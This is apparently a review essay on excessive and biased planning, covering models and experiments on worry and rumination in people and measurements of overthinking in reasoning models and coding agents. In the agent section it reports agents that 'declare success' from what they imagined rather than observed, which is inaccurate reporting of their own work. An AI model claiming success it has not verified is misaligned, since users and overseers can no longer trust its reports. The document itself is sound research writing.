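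The model does not explain why people think for too long. The simulated planner's values are too pessimistic, but it computes them all completely and then stops. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that in the brain the bias might involve replaying pessimistic sequences too often, which would resemble worry and rumination, but they did not simulate this. They also allow that the pessimism could be about how the world responds to a person's actions rather than the actions themselves. This would produce similar behaviour, but a therapist would need to challenge a different belief.

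Beliefs about control are also central to the neural-network model of Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield (2026), in *Understanding human meta-control and its pathologies using deep neural networks*. They trained people and artificial networks on a task in which the player's control over events changed. The networks learned to adapt to these changes only if they also had to predict *action prediction errors*, which are mismatches between the action a player chooses and the one that occurs. Networks that learned to overestimate or underestimate their control behaved in ways that partly matched people with depressive, anxious or compulsive traits. In this model, an agent that misjudges its control also misjudges how much effort to spend on controlling events. Pessimism develops here through training, whereas Zorowitz and colleagues set it by hand.

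### Searching for an explanation

The accounts so far mostly concern the future, so they fit worry better than rumination. Two others treat rumination as an attempt to resolve uncertainty about the present by going over the past.

*Modelling rumination as a state-inference process* (Rachel Bedder, Sashank Pisupati and Yael Niv, 2023) describes a person who, after a bad experience, draws on memories to work out what kind of situation they are in, which they must do before they can decide how to act. In this model, sampling from memory for a long time can be the best policy. The person needs more samples when the possible losses are larger, when bad situations are more likely to begin with, and when the samples vary more than expected.

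A larger possible loss can make a person think for much longer before acting, as an invented example shows. A friend has stopped replying to messages, and is equally likely to be angry or busy. Each memory of the friend's recent behaviour points to the true explanation 60% of the time. If acting on the right explanation gains 1 and acting on the wrong one loses 3, the person needs to be more than 75% sure before acting. The memories supporting one explanation must then outnumber those supporting the other by three, which takes about eight memories on average. If acting on the wrong explanation would lose 19, the person must be more than 95% sure, which requires a lead of eight and about 37 memories on average.

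The long search in this example is reasonable only if the memories are informative. If each memory is equally likely to point either way but the thinker believes the memories are informative, reaching a lead of eight takes 64 memories on average, and the conclusion is a matter of chance.

Max Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Oversampled and undersolved*, see rumination as a failed search for a course of action. They use *active inference*, a theory in which an organism chooses actions both to reach the outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. Solving a problem means generating possible courses of action, evaluating them and carrying one out. Berg and colleagues propose that people generate these options from what they did in similar earlier states. Someone who is depressed and inactive therefore thinks mainly of things they did when they were depressed and inactive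 before. None of these would resolve the uncertainty, so the person keeps generating more.

These two accounts have different implications for treatment. If Bedder and colleagues are right, some rumination should end when the person gets a clear answer, even an unwelcome one. If Berg and colleagues are right, the person needs a different starting point, and getting up and doing something could help even if it is unrelated to the problem. Both could be true of different people, or of one person at different times. Changes in the thinker's beliefs during sampling are a practical sign that it is useful. A person who has gone over fifty memories and is exactly as unsure as before is much like the checker that never updates its estimate of error.

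### Distinguishing the accounts

Several of these accounts can explain the same behaviour. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* modelled how cautiously mice approached an unfamiliar object. The data could not show whether a timid mouse expected more danger than a bold one or gave more weight to the same danger. Choices and thinking times in one ordinary task will rarely show which of two such explanations is correct.

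Tasks that remove one possible cause at a time are more informative. One such task could offer the plan with a 10% chance of losing 50 as a single choice, with known odds and no later decisions. A planner that judges a plan by the worst fifth of its outcomes values it at −20. The planner of Zorowitz and colleagues values it at its average, +4, however pessimistic that planner is, because there is no later choice to get wrong. The avoidable loss of 10 gives the opposite result. Nothing in that example is random, so the worst-fifth planner expects to avoid the loss and does not lower the value of earlier states, while the pessimistic planner lowers their value even several steps before the loss.

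The table extends this approach to the other accounts. Each test changes one part of the problem and keeps the rest the same, so researchers could apply it to a person, an animal or a program.

| Account | Change to make | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages of meta-control (Hitchcock and Frank) | Break an open-ended problem into defined subgoals, without adding information | Thinking becomes shorter, although the threat is the same |
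| Reward for admitting thoughts (Hitchcock) | Increase the reward for having a thought, whether or not it is useful | Thinking becomes more repetitive, although nothing more is at stake |
| Threshold for stopping (Sharp) | Lower the standard for an acceptable plan | Planning stops sooner, although the planner's predictions are the same |
| New threats that restart planning (Sharp) | Restrict the imagined situation to relevant details | There are fewer rounds of planning, although each round is as thorough as before |
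| Planning by the worst outcomes (Gagne and Dayan) | Make the worst outcome worse and the others better, so that the average stays the same | Caution or search increases, even in a single choice with known odds |
| Pessimism about later choices (Zorowitz and colleagues) | Let the planner commit now to the safe option later | Fear at a distance disappears; without the commitment, extra options are less attractive than they are to other planners |
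| Misjudged control (Sandbrink and colleagues) | Change how reliably the planner's chosen actions take place | Effort fails to adjust to the new level of control, although the rewards are the same |
| Inferring one's situation (Bedder and colleagues) | Reveal the true situation | Thinking stops, even if the news is bad |
| Poor supply of candidate actions (Berg and colleagues) | Suggest actions outside the planner's usual repertoire | The search ends, although the stakes and the standard for stopping are the same |

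## Experiments on planning in anxious, ruminating and compulsive people

Planning is excessive if it continues after further thought has stopped being worthwhile, and biased if it gives some possibilities more attention or weight than they deserve. It can also be both. Experimenters usually infer these faults from people's choices in games and compare the results with the same people's answers to symptom questionnaires.

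### Social anxiety in a patent race

The best evidence that some anxious people plan more than other people comes from a game about competing firms. In *Increased and biased deliberation in social anxiety*, Hunter, Meer and colleagues (2022) had people play 80 rounds of this "patent race" online. In each round the player has 4 dollars and the opponent has 5, and each decides how many whole dollars to invest. Whoever invests more wins 10 dollars, and nobody wins if they tie. Both keep whatever they did not invest. The opponent was a computer program that copied the moves of earlier human players, so each player had to learn what opponents tended to do.

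Suppose the player invests 4 dollars and the opponent invests 2. The player wins the prize but has nothing left over, so earns 10 dollars. The table shows what each possible investment would have earned against the opponent's 2 dollars.

| Player's investment (dollars) | Earnings if the opponent invests 2 | Compared with the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | worse |
| 1 | 3 | worse |
| 2 | 2 (a tie) | worse |
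| 3 | 11 | better |
| 4 | 10 | the actual choice |

A model-free learner takes one lesson from this round, which is that investing 4 dollars earned 10. A model-based learner also works out the other rows, and discovers that 3 dollars would have been enough. Psychologists call this *counterfactual updating*, because the player learns from moves they did not make. Hunter and colleagues measured it with a parameter $\delta$, which is unrelated to the prediction error of the same name. After each round, the value $V_k$ of investing $k$ dollars changes to

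$$V_k^{\text{new}}=\frac{\phi N V_k+\theta_k R_k}{\phi N+1},$$

where $R_k$ is what that investment earned or would have earned, $N$ is a running count of past experience, and $\phi$ sets how fast old experience fades. The weight $\theta_k$ is 1 for the investment the player chose and $\delta$ for all the others.

To see what $\delta$ does, suppose every investment starts with a value of 5, $N$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0.5. After the round in the table, the value of investing 4 dollars rises to 8.3 for every player. For a player with $\delta=1$, the value of investing 3 dollars rises to 9, so that player will probably switch to 3 dollars. For a player with $\delta=0$, the value of investing 3 dollars falls to 1.7, so that player will probably invest 4 dollars again.

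The researchers recruited 1,000 people in two groups of 500. Of the 966 who finished, they excluded 223 who got almost nothing right on a short reasoning test or made the same move in nearly every round. This left 743 people, 412 in the first group and 331 in the second. In both groups, people who reported more social anxiety tended to have higher values of $\delta$. The relationship is reliable but small. The pooled result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, so social anxiety accounts for less than 2% of the variance in $\delta$.

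A second version of the model gave separate weights to moves that would have earned more than the player's actual choice and moves that would have earned less. Only the weight on better moves rose with social anxiety, again in both groups. In the example round, a socially anxious player would give extra weight to the 11 dollars they could have earned, but not to the three moves that would have earned less. This resembles the "if only" thoughts that socially anxious people often have after a conversation. The second group also answered questions about other disorders, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for compulsive symptoms and for general anxiety and depression.

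An earlier version of the article was titled *Excessive deliberation in social anxiety*. The published title, with "increased and biased", fits the results better. A higher $\delta$ means that a person learns more from each round, but it does not show that the extra thinking takes more time and effort than it is worth. The game did not penalize thinking, and the analysis used people's choices, not the time they took. Hunter and colleagues describe the result as a rare example of enhanced function in a disorder. They did not measure rumination, so the connection between learning from a missed 11 dollars and going over a party for days afterwards is still an inference.

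### Compulsive symptoms and the two-step task

For compulsive symptoms, the relationship seems to go in the opposite direction. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, used the *two-step task*, a common laboratory measure of planning. A person first chooses between two pictures. The left one might lead to a blue screen 70% of the time and an orange screen 30% of the time, while the right one has the reverse odds. On that screen, the person chooses between two more pictures, each of which may pay 25 cents. Each picture's chance of paying drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

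Rounds are most informative when the first choice leads to the less likely screen. Suppose someone picks the left picture, unexpectedly reaches the orange screen and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick left again, because a reward followed that choice. A planner becomes more likely to pick right, because right usually leads to the orange screen.

In a first online sample of 548 people, model-based control was 14% weaker for each standard deviation increase in symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A second sample of 1,413 people answered 209 questions about nine kinds of symptoms, and a statistical analysis reduced their answers to three dimensions. Model-based control was 17% weaker for each standard deviation increase in compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, but had no detectable relationship with anxiety and depression. Social withdrawal was associated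 with slightly stronger model-based control, but only when the analysis adjusted for the other two dimensions.

The compulsive dimension includes obsessions and preoccupations as well as repeated actions. People who reported more of these recurring thoughts planned less in the task, so repetitive thinking does not necessarily mean too much planning. Gillan and colleagues suggest that some of it could be "habits of thought", which people fall into much as they do habits of action.

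Later work with patients supports the result. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* tested 285 people with OCD, generalized anxiety disorder or both. Those who reported more compulsivity planned less, whatever their diagnosis, while general distress was not reliably related to planning. The review *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* uses the 2016 findings to argue that weak planning makes people rely more on habit.

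Hunter and colleagues did not find this pattern in the patent race. They gave their second group the same 209 questions and found no link between compulsive symptoms and $\delta$. They point out that the patent race needs only one decision per round, and that the usual measure of planning in the two-step task partly reflects how consistently a person chooses. The sample may also have been too small. Gillan and colleagues calculated that they would need between 1,223 and 1,637 people to detect the effect of OCD symptoms reliably, and the second patent-race group had 331. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the original finding.

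The two-step task can also mismeasure planning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* explains that people who misunderstand the instructions can look model-free, and that simulated model-free learners can look model-based under some conditions. In the 2016 data, people who said they disliked thinking about complex problems scored lower on planning, which may reflect their interest in the task more than their mental health.

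People with depression show little sign of excess planning in this task. *Investigating disorder-specific and transdiagnostic alterations in model-based and model-free decision-making* (2024) compared small groups of patients with depression, OCD or schizophrenia and proposed *improving* model-based behaviour as a possible aim of treatment.

### Cutting off a plan at a loss

People can also distort a plan by leaving part of it out, as in aversive pruning. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, taught 46 healthy volunteers a map of six boxes. Each box had two keys leading to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had to earn as much as they could in two to eight moves, and there are 256 possible sequences of eight moves.

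Some moves brought a large loss but made a later gain of 140 possible. The loss was 140 for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 70 for the third. When it was 140, there was always an equally good route that avoided it, so volunteers could ignore the moves after the loss without ending up worse off. When it was 70, ignoring those moves meant giving up a profit. Volunteers stopped planning at the large loss to about the same extent in all three groups. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. A general dislike of losses did not explain the pattern.

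The shortcut can lead people to reject profitable plans. Someone who stops thinking ahead at 60% of large losses will, on average, count only 40% of the gains and losses that follow. They would value a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 at $-70+0.4\times140=-14$, and so turn down a net gain of 70.

Volunteers with more symptoms of mild depression cut off their plans more often, but a later study of depressed people did not find this link. In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) compared 30 depressed people who were not taking antidepressants with 31 healthy people. They expected the depressed group to stop *less* often at losses, and therefore to think more about bad outcomes. But the two groups behaved alike, and the evidence for no difference was nearly four times as strong as the evidence for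 a difference. How often people stopped at losses was also unrelated to the severity of their depression. Because the patients had mild or moderate depression, the result may not apply to severe cases.

### Planning before it is necessary

Sharp Lab's *worry as planning* describes a more direct test of excess planning, in which people lose points if they start to plan too early. Participants learn a map of images and then make four decisions in a row to reach a goal. To reach a snorkel, which might be worth 400 points, they must choose correctly from the first decision, but reaching a top hat depends only on the last two decisions. At every decision, participants can let the computer choose at random and receive 100 points. Someone who wants the top hat should therefore let the computer make the first two decisions, collect 200 points, and start planning at the third.

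Without time pressure, most participants learned when to begin planning. Those who worried more were worse at this, and worry correlated at −0.63 with a score for timing. Under time pressure, participants generally failed to delay planning, and frequent worriers tended to miss the goal altogether.

These results come from pilot studies with 14, 16 and 10 participants. Even with 16 people, a correlation of −0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.86. The timing score also combines two abilities, handing over control when planning is useless and taking it back when planning is needed, so a worrier could score badly by planning too late as well as too early. The design is still valuable because it explicitly penalizes early planning, unlike the patent race and the two-step task.

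### Rumination and performance on other tasks

Comparing people with different symptoms cannot show what rumination does to thinking. In *Rumination Derails Reinforcement Learning with Possible Implications for Ineffective Behavior*, Hitchcock, Forman and colleagues (2022) tried to produce rumination in the laboratory. They analysed results from 49 students with raised depression scores who played a learning game. On each trial, a student chose one of three pictures that differed in colour, texture and shape. Students were not told which feature, such as green or plaid, raised a picture's chance of reward from 25% to 75%.

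Before each game, students spent 20 seconds on two prompts. The prompts encouraged rumination ("why you react the way you do") in one half of the session and were neutral ("clouds forming in the sky") in the other. Students chose the correct picture on 53% of trials in the ruminative half and 56% in the neutral half. The same students did both halves, so differences between people cannot explain the gap.

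It is less certain that rumination caused this effect. The students' own ratings gave only weak evidence that the prompts made them ruminate, and their positive feelings were, if anything, slightly higher after the ruminative prompts. The effect also appeared only in the less depressed students, whose accuracy fell from 58% to 54%. The more depressed students scored 53% in both halves, perhaps because they ruminated regardless of the prompt. Students who said they often ruminated did not do worse overall, although, judging by the model, they paid attention to fewer features at once.

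A person might also ruminate because they have trouble suppressing unwanted thoughts. Singh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional modulation of inhibitory control in rumination from empirical and computational perspectives*, tested a related ability in 151 people with no history of mental illness. Participants thought about a recent trouble for two minutes, then did two tasks in varying order. In one, they identified the ink colour of words such as "green" printed in red. Everyone was slower when the word and ink disagreed, but the slowdown was larger in people who scored higher on *brooding*, the more harmful form of rumination, especially if they did this task straight after thinking about their trouble.

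That result did not hold in a stricter analysis that allowed the size of the slowdown to vary from person to person. The researchers estimated that they would need about 1,100 participants to test it properly. Every participant also thought about something troubling first, so there was no neutral condition for comparison.

Larger datasets suggest that any such effect is small. Lopez, Lohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Perseverative Negative Thinking, Self-Control, and Executive Functioning in Symptoms of Depression*, combined 223 studies with 50,987 participants and found a correlation of only −0.07 between repetitive negative thinking and performance on laboratory tests of mental control. Williams, Bomyea and colleagues (2026), in *Repetitive negative thinking is associated with conflict-related neural activity*, found no relationship between repetitive negative thinking and the standard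 behavioural measures in a test of distraction. It did relate to brain activity and to a decision model fitted to participants' choices, but the study had only 37 participants.

Lopez and colleagues also analyzed 28 longitudinal samples. Symptoms of depression and anxiety predicted later repetitive negative thinking, with a correlation of 0.17 after adjusting for starting levels. Repetitive negative thinking predicted later symptoms less strongly, at 0.11. Each probably contributes a little to the other, so if an experiment finds unusual planning in anxious people, the planning may be a result of their anxiety rather than its cause.

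### Evidence for excess and for bias

There is stronger evidence for biased planning than for excess planning. In the patent race, socially anxious people in two separate groups gave extra weight to one kind of missed opportunity. In the card game, rumination was linked to extra weight on the worst outcomes, which also suggests bias. Cutting off plans when they reach a loss is another clear bias, but healthy and depressed people share it, so it does not help explain depression.

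Only Sharp's pilot studies tested directly for excessive planning. In research cited by Huys and colleagues on a puzzle called the Tower of London, depressed people spent longer and longer on the harder problems without making better choices. They could have been overthinking, or depression could make each step of planning slower or less accurate.

Most of these studies are correlational, and the largest recruited paid volunteers online, who reported their own symptoms. Neither the patent-race study nor the 2016 two-step study included a questionnaire about rumination. Social anxiety and depression served as proxies, although many people with either condition may ruminate very little. Results for worry may not apply to rumination either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Worry and Rumination* (Stade and Ruscio, 2022) found correlations of 0.57 to 0.62 between the two after correcting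 for measurement error, so they share only about a third of their variation.

### The dispute over whether rumination is useful

Thinking about a problem for weeks could be reasonable if the problem is important and hard. In *The Bright Side of Being Blue* (2009), Paul Andrews and J. Anderson Thomson argued that depression evolved to help people analyse complex problems, particularly social ones such as a conflict with a partner. In their theory, people who ruminate divide the problem into smaller parts and work through them. Other symptoms of depression, such as losing pleasure in food or company, reduce distractions from this work.

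Poor performance on laboratory tasks does not refute Andrews and Thomson's theory. Working memory is limited, so they expect someone absorbed in a serious problem to do worse at everything else. They would predict a drop like the one from 56% to 53% in the learning game.

A better test of the theory is whether rumination helps with the kind of problem it is supposed to solve. In a 1995 experiment, Sonja Lyubomirsky and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema asked students to propose solutions to conflicts between people. Among students in a low mood, those who had just ruminated gave worse solutions than those who had just thought about something else. The result is evidence against the theory, although the conflicts were hypothetical and the students had minutes rather than weeks to think about them.

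The order in which mood and rumination change only partly supports the theory. The theory says that low mood sets off analysis, and Lopez and colleagues found that symptoms predict later repetitive thinking. But if the analysis solved people's problems, more of it should eventually lead to fewer symptoms, and they found that it predicted more symptoms. *Temporal dynamics of rumination in daily life* likewise reports that rumination predicted a rise in depressed mood at the next measurement. A defender of the theory could answer that analysis is painful before it helps, and that a short study would record only the pain.

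Part of the disagreement may come from using "rumination" for two different activities. Researchers distinguish brooding from reflective pondering, in which a person deliberately tries to understand a problem. In the research Singh and colleagues review, brooding predicts worse depression later, while reflective pondering predicts milder depression. Stade and Ruscio found that worry is less strongly linked to reflection than to rumination as a whole. The argument that rumination can be useful analysis is therefore more plausible for reflection than for brooding.

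People's belief that rumination helps them is poor evidence that it does. In the daily-life study, people who held such beliefs more strongly ruminated more. They may sometimes be right. Edward Watkins and Nolen-Hoeksema have suggested that one successful episode can start a habit, after which low mood triggers rumination even when there is no problem that thinking could solve. Rumination could then help occasionally but still do harm overall. To find out how often it helps, researchers would have to follow people's real problems and record whether each new bout of thinking changed what they intended to do.

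## Measurements of overthinking in reasoning models

Researchers can test whether thinking helped much more easily in a reasoning model than in a person. The model's reasoning is a text, so they can cut it off at any point, ask for an answer, and see whether the rest of the text made the answer better or worse. They can also give the same model the same question fifty times. Such experiments have produced several measures of overthinking, which don't always agree.

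### Text after the first right answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that early reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as ordinary language models to add 2 and 3. One reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, solved the problem 13 times in one response, at one point converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

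Chen and colleagues then tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose traces are public, on school and competition mathematics. Both usually gave two to four solutions per response, and slightly more on the easiest problems than on the hardest. When a response contained the right answer at all, the first solution had it in more than 92% of cases. To measure the waste, the researchers defined *outcome efficiency* as

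$$\text{outcome efficiency}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}c_k\,\frac{f_k}{L_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $L_k$ is the length of response $k$ in tokens, and $f_k$ is the number of tokens up to the first right answer. The factor $c_k$ is 1 if the response contains a right answer and 0 otherwise. QwQ's response to the sum of 2 and 3 reached the answer after 39 of its 901 tokens, so its efficiency was 4.3%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, QwQ averaged 52% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%.

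Outcome efficiency relies on hindsight, because a model does not know that its first answer is right. A model with a 10% chance of error may be wise to check its answer once. If the check takes as long as the solution did and finds no error, the model scores 50%, about the same as the two models on MATH500. A score near 50% is therefore weak evidence of overthinking, though a score of 4.3% on a trivial sum is strong evidence.

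A second measure, *process efficiency*, avoids part of this difficulty by calculating the share of tokens that go to solutions using a new strategy. On MATH500, this was 71% for QwQ and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, so about a third of the text repeated an approach the model had already used.

Some researchers measure overthinking by the length of a model's response, which is easy to count. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) uses this definition and extends the tests from mathematics to other subjects and levels of difficulty. However, the benefit of a longer response depends on the problem. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about four times as much as an ordinary mathematical model on primary-school problems and scored 0.8 percentage points higher. On MATH500, it wrote between four and five times as much and scored 9.6 points higher. The two models differ in other ways too,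 so length may not explain the whole gain.

### Repetition and "rumination"

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) examined the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1. The model typically restates the problem, works through it to a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer in several cycles. In some cycles it tries a new approach, in some it starts one and abandons it, and in many it returns to an idea it has already examined. The paper calls this last behaviour *rumination*, in the sense of a cow chewing its cud rather than the clinical symptom.

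In one example, the model had to count the ways of seating eight people around a table with three of them sitting together. It first treated the three as a block and got the correct answer, 720. In its second cycle it fixed one person's seat and got 240. In the thirteenth it was still comparing the two methods, and in the twentieth it got 480.

The researchers measured rumination as the share of five-word sequences in a trace that were repeats. They also measured how varied the vocabulary was, adjusted for trace length. On harder mathematics problems, the traces had more repeated sequences and less varied vocabulary. There was also some evidence that incorrect traces were more repetitive than correct ones.

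The repetition rate is only a rough measure of useless thought. It counts the terms that a careful check of a calculation has to repeat, and it misses a worry that is reworded each time. Longer texts also have more opportunities to repeat a phrase, and harder problems produce longer texts. Length cannot fully explain the repetition rate, because the rate did not follow the total amount of reasoning across four kinds of task. But the comparison of easy and hard mathematics does not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length.

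### Questions that cannot be answered

A model should need little thought to see that a question lacks essential information. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) took ordinary school problems and deleted one necessary number from each. They also wrote 50 questions about formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" The best response to these questions is to point out what is missing and stop.

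Reasoning models usually wrote two to four times as much when a school problem was missing a number. DeepSeek-R1 went from 1,226 tokens on the original problems to 3,246 on the altered ones, and pointed out the gap in only 16.5% of its answers. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, wrote about 200 tokens either way and pointed out the gap 47% of the time. Reasoning training doesn't always make a model less likely to point out the gap. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so most often, at 56%, although it also wrote more than twice as much as on the original problems.

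The models often detected that the questions were flawed. Another language model checked the traces step by step and found doubt about whether the question was solvable in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the altered school problems, on average at about the second step. QwQ-32B expressed doubt in every response to the undefined formulas, yet it wrote nearly 8,000 tokens on average and never declined to answer. Some of these doubts may have been passing remarks. But further calculation is almost useless once a model has correctly flagged a missing number, so these traces are clearer evidence of a failure to stop than long traces on solvable problems.

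Irrelevant information can also make a model reason for longer. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 factual questions along with a passage of text. The model used about 200 tokens when the passage contained the answer and about 1,300 when the passage was irrelevant. In 94% of the irrelevant cases, it correctly responded that it did not know.

### Losing a right answer

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured verbose and harmful overthinking separately by cutting each reasoning trace after every step. At each cut, they added a statement that the model had suddenly found the answer, which forced it to give one.

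Let $a_i$ be the model's answer after $i$ steps of reasoning, $y$ the correct answer and $N$ the number of steps in the full trace. The first sufficient point is

$$\tau=\min\{i : a_i=y\},$$

which is infinite if the model is never right. Any reasoning after $\tau$ is overthinking on this definition. It is verbose if the final answer $a_N$ is still right, and harmful if $a_N$ is wrong. The harmful rate $H$ is the share of all questions on which the model was right at some point but wrong at the end.

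The table gives the results, in percent, for two text-only tests. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model and test | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy if stopped at the first right answer | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
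| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Reasoning helped both models on both tests, but on a fifth to a third of the questions they reached the right answer and then switched to a wrong one. On tests with images, the rate of harmful reasoning averaged about 10%.

No real system could achieve the accuracy in the fourth column, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing which answer is right. The method may also count lucky guesses. A model that guessed each option of a four-option question in turn would be right at some point, and would seem to have lost the answer if it then switched again. Caldarella and colleagues reply that the harmful rate was higher for open questions (24%) than for multiple-choice ones (11%), where guesses are more likely to be right. The AIME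 results support them, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a model will rarely guess correctly.

A second language model classified 4,842 of the harmful traces from the tests with images. Most errors came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic, and few came from arithmetic. In one trace, the model correctly counted six bricks, then reported a gap that was not in the picture and changed its answer to five.

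Caldarella and colleagues tried ending each trace once the model's answer had stayed the same for two steps. This shortened the traces by 70%, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. A stable answer is a poor sign that the model can stop reasoning, because models sometimes lose the right answer and recover it later in the trace.

### Agents that simulate instead of acting

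An agent can often learn more from a quick test than from further thought. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, defined overthinking in agents as relying on internal reasoning when they should get information from their environment. They studied 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent must fix by editing and running code.

"The Danger of Overthinking" looks for three patterns in the behavior of AI agents. In *analysis paralysis*, the agent keeps planning and hardly acts. In *rogue actions*, it issues several dependent commands at once without checking whether the first one worked. In *premature disengagement*, it gives up or declares success based on what it has imagined rather than observed. In all three, the agent relies on simulation instead of feedback, but the last two can involve very little thinking.

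The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the full record of each run and scored it from 0 to 10, without information on whether the fix had worked. Four human experts scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's. Twenty runs is a small check for a dataset of 4,018 (3,908 in the article's results section).

Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Among reasoning models, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But this association comes from comparing different models, and smaller models both had higher overthinking scores and solved fewer problems. Weak programming ability could cause both, for instance if an agent guesses when it cannot understand an error message.

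In one experiment, Cuadron and colleagues removed the differences between models by using only o1. They ran it several times on the same problems at its low reasoning setting and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run, low reasoning | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scoring of two runs, low reasoning | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scoring of three runs, low reasoning | 30.3% | $1,200 |
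| One run, high reasoning | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Choosing between two runs at random would solve 21% of problems on average, so choosing by score added about 6 percentage points. The score therefore helps predict which of two runs by the same model on the same problem will succeed. The experiment does not show that overthinking caused the failures. An agent that is already failing may start to guess or give up, and the score would then be detecting that failure.

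Results for o1 also show that this kind of overthinking is different from length. Its average overthinking score was 2.8 at the low setting, where it writes less, and 2.4 at the high setting. (The article's text puts the difference at 35%, but its averages imply about 14%.) When o1 at the high setting could issue commands through a built-in format for calling tools, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Part of what looked like a preference for thinking may therefore have been trouble with the interface.

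### Dropping good ideas too early

A model can also write a long trace without thinking enough about any one idea. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this *underthinking* in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. When QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 answered difficult problems incorrectly, they used 225% more tokens than in correct responses and changed their line of thought far more often.

Their measure applies only to wrong responses:

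$$\text{underthinking score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{L_k-g_k}{L_k}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of wrong responses, $L_k$ is again the length of response $k$, and $g_k$ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first line of thought that could have led to the right answer. If there is none, $g_k$ equals $L_k$ and the response adds nothing to the score. In one response with 25 lines of thought, the first could have led to the right answer and ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, which gives a score of 0.95. On AIME 2024, the average score was 0.65 for QwQ and 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1.

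Wang and colleagues report that more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct line of thought. That figure is probably too high, because the language models they used to judge each line wrongly approved 18% of the incorrect ones in a test. If such mistakes are independent, the models have a 70% chance of approving at least one line in a response with six incorrect lines.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention. They made QwQ less likely to write words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", and its accuracy improved on several difficult tests without retraining. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also finds that premature switching is more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

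Measures of underthinking and harmful overthinking can flag the same trace. If a model starts well, moves on to another idea and ends with a wrong answer, Wang and colleagues would say it thought too little about its first idea. Caldarella and colleagues would say it thought too long, provided it could already have given the right answer when it moved on. In either case, making every trace shorter or every trace longer would not address the problem.

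*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests whether models think too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is high only when both scores are high. Claude Sonnet 4, answering without a reasoning trace, scored 97.4 on the easy questions and 32.1 on the hard ones. Its combined score was 48.3, while the ordinary average of the two scores is about 65.

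### Whether length causes errors

Hard problems produce both longer traces and more wrong answers, so trace length and errors will be correlated even if length does no harm. Suppose length has no effect on accuracy, and a model answers 100 easy questions in 1,000 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in 5,000 tokens each and gets 50 right. Its wrong answers will average about 4,600 tokens and its right ones about 2,400.

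Asking the same question many times removes this problem. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces from DeepSeek-R1 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then fell. The same happened when the model multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. With shorter numbers it always succeeded, and with numbers of more than 12 digits it almost always failed, regardless of trace length.

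The comparison is fairer, but the direction of causation is still uncertain. An early error may itself lengthen a trace by leading to contradictions that the model then tries to resolve.

Researchers have to set the length of a model's reasoning to test whether length causes errors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that asked for more or less reasoning. It also sampled five responses to each question without controlling length, then ranked them by length. One task gave a model a simple fact, such as "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were, which was always two. Another task used logic puzzles with many interlocking clues.

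| Task and model | Longer traces, with length chosen by the model | Longer traces, with length set by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| The same with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy falls from 70% to 30% | No clear change |
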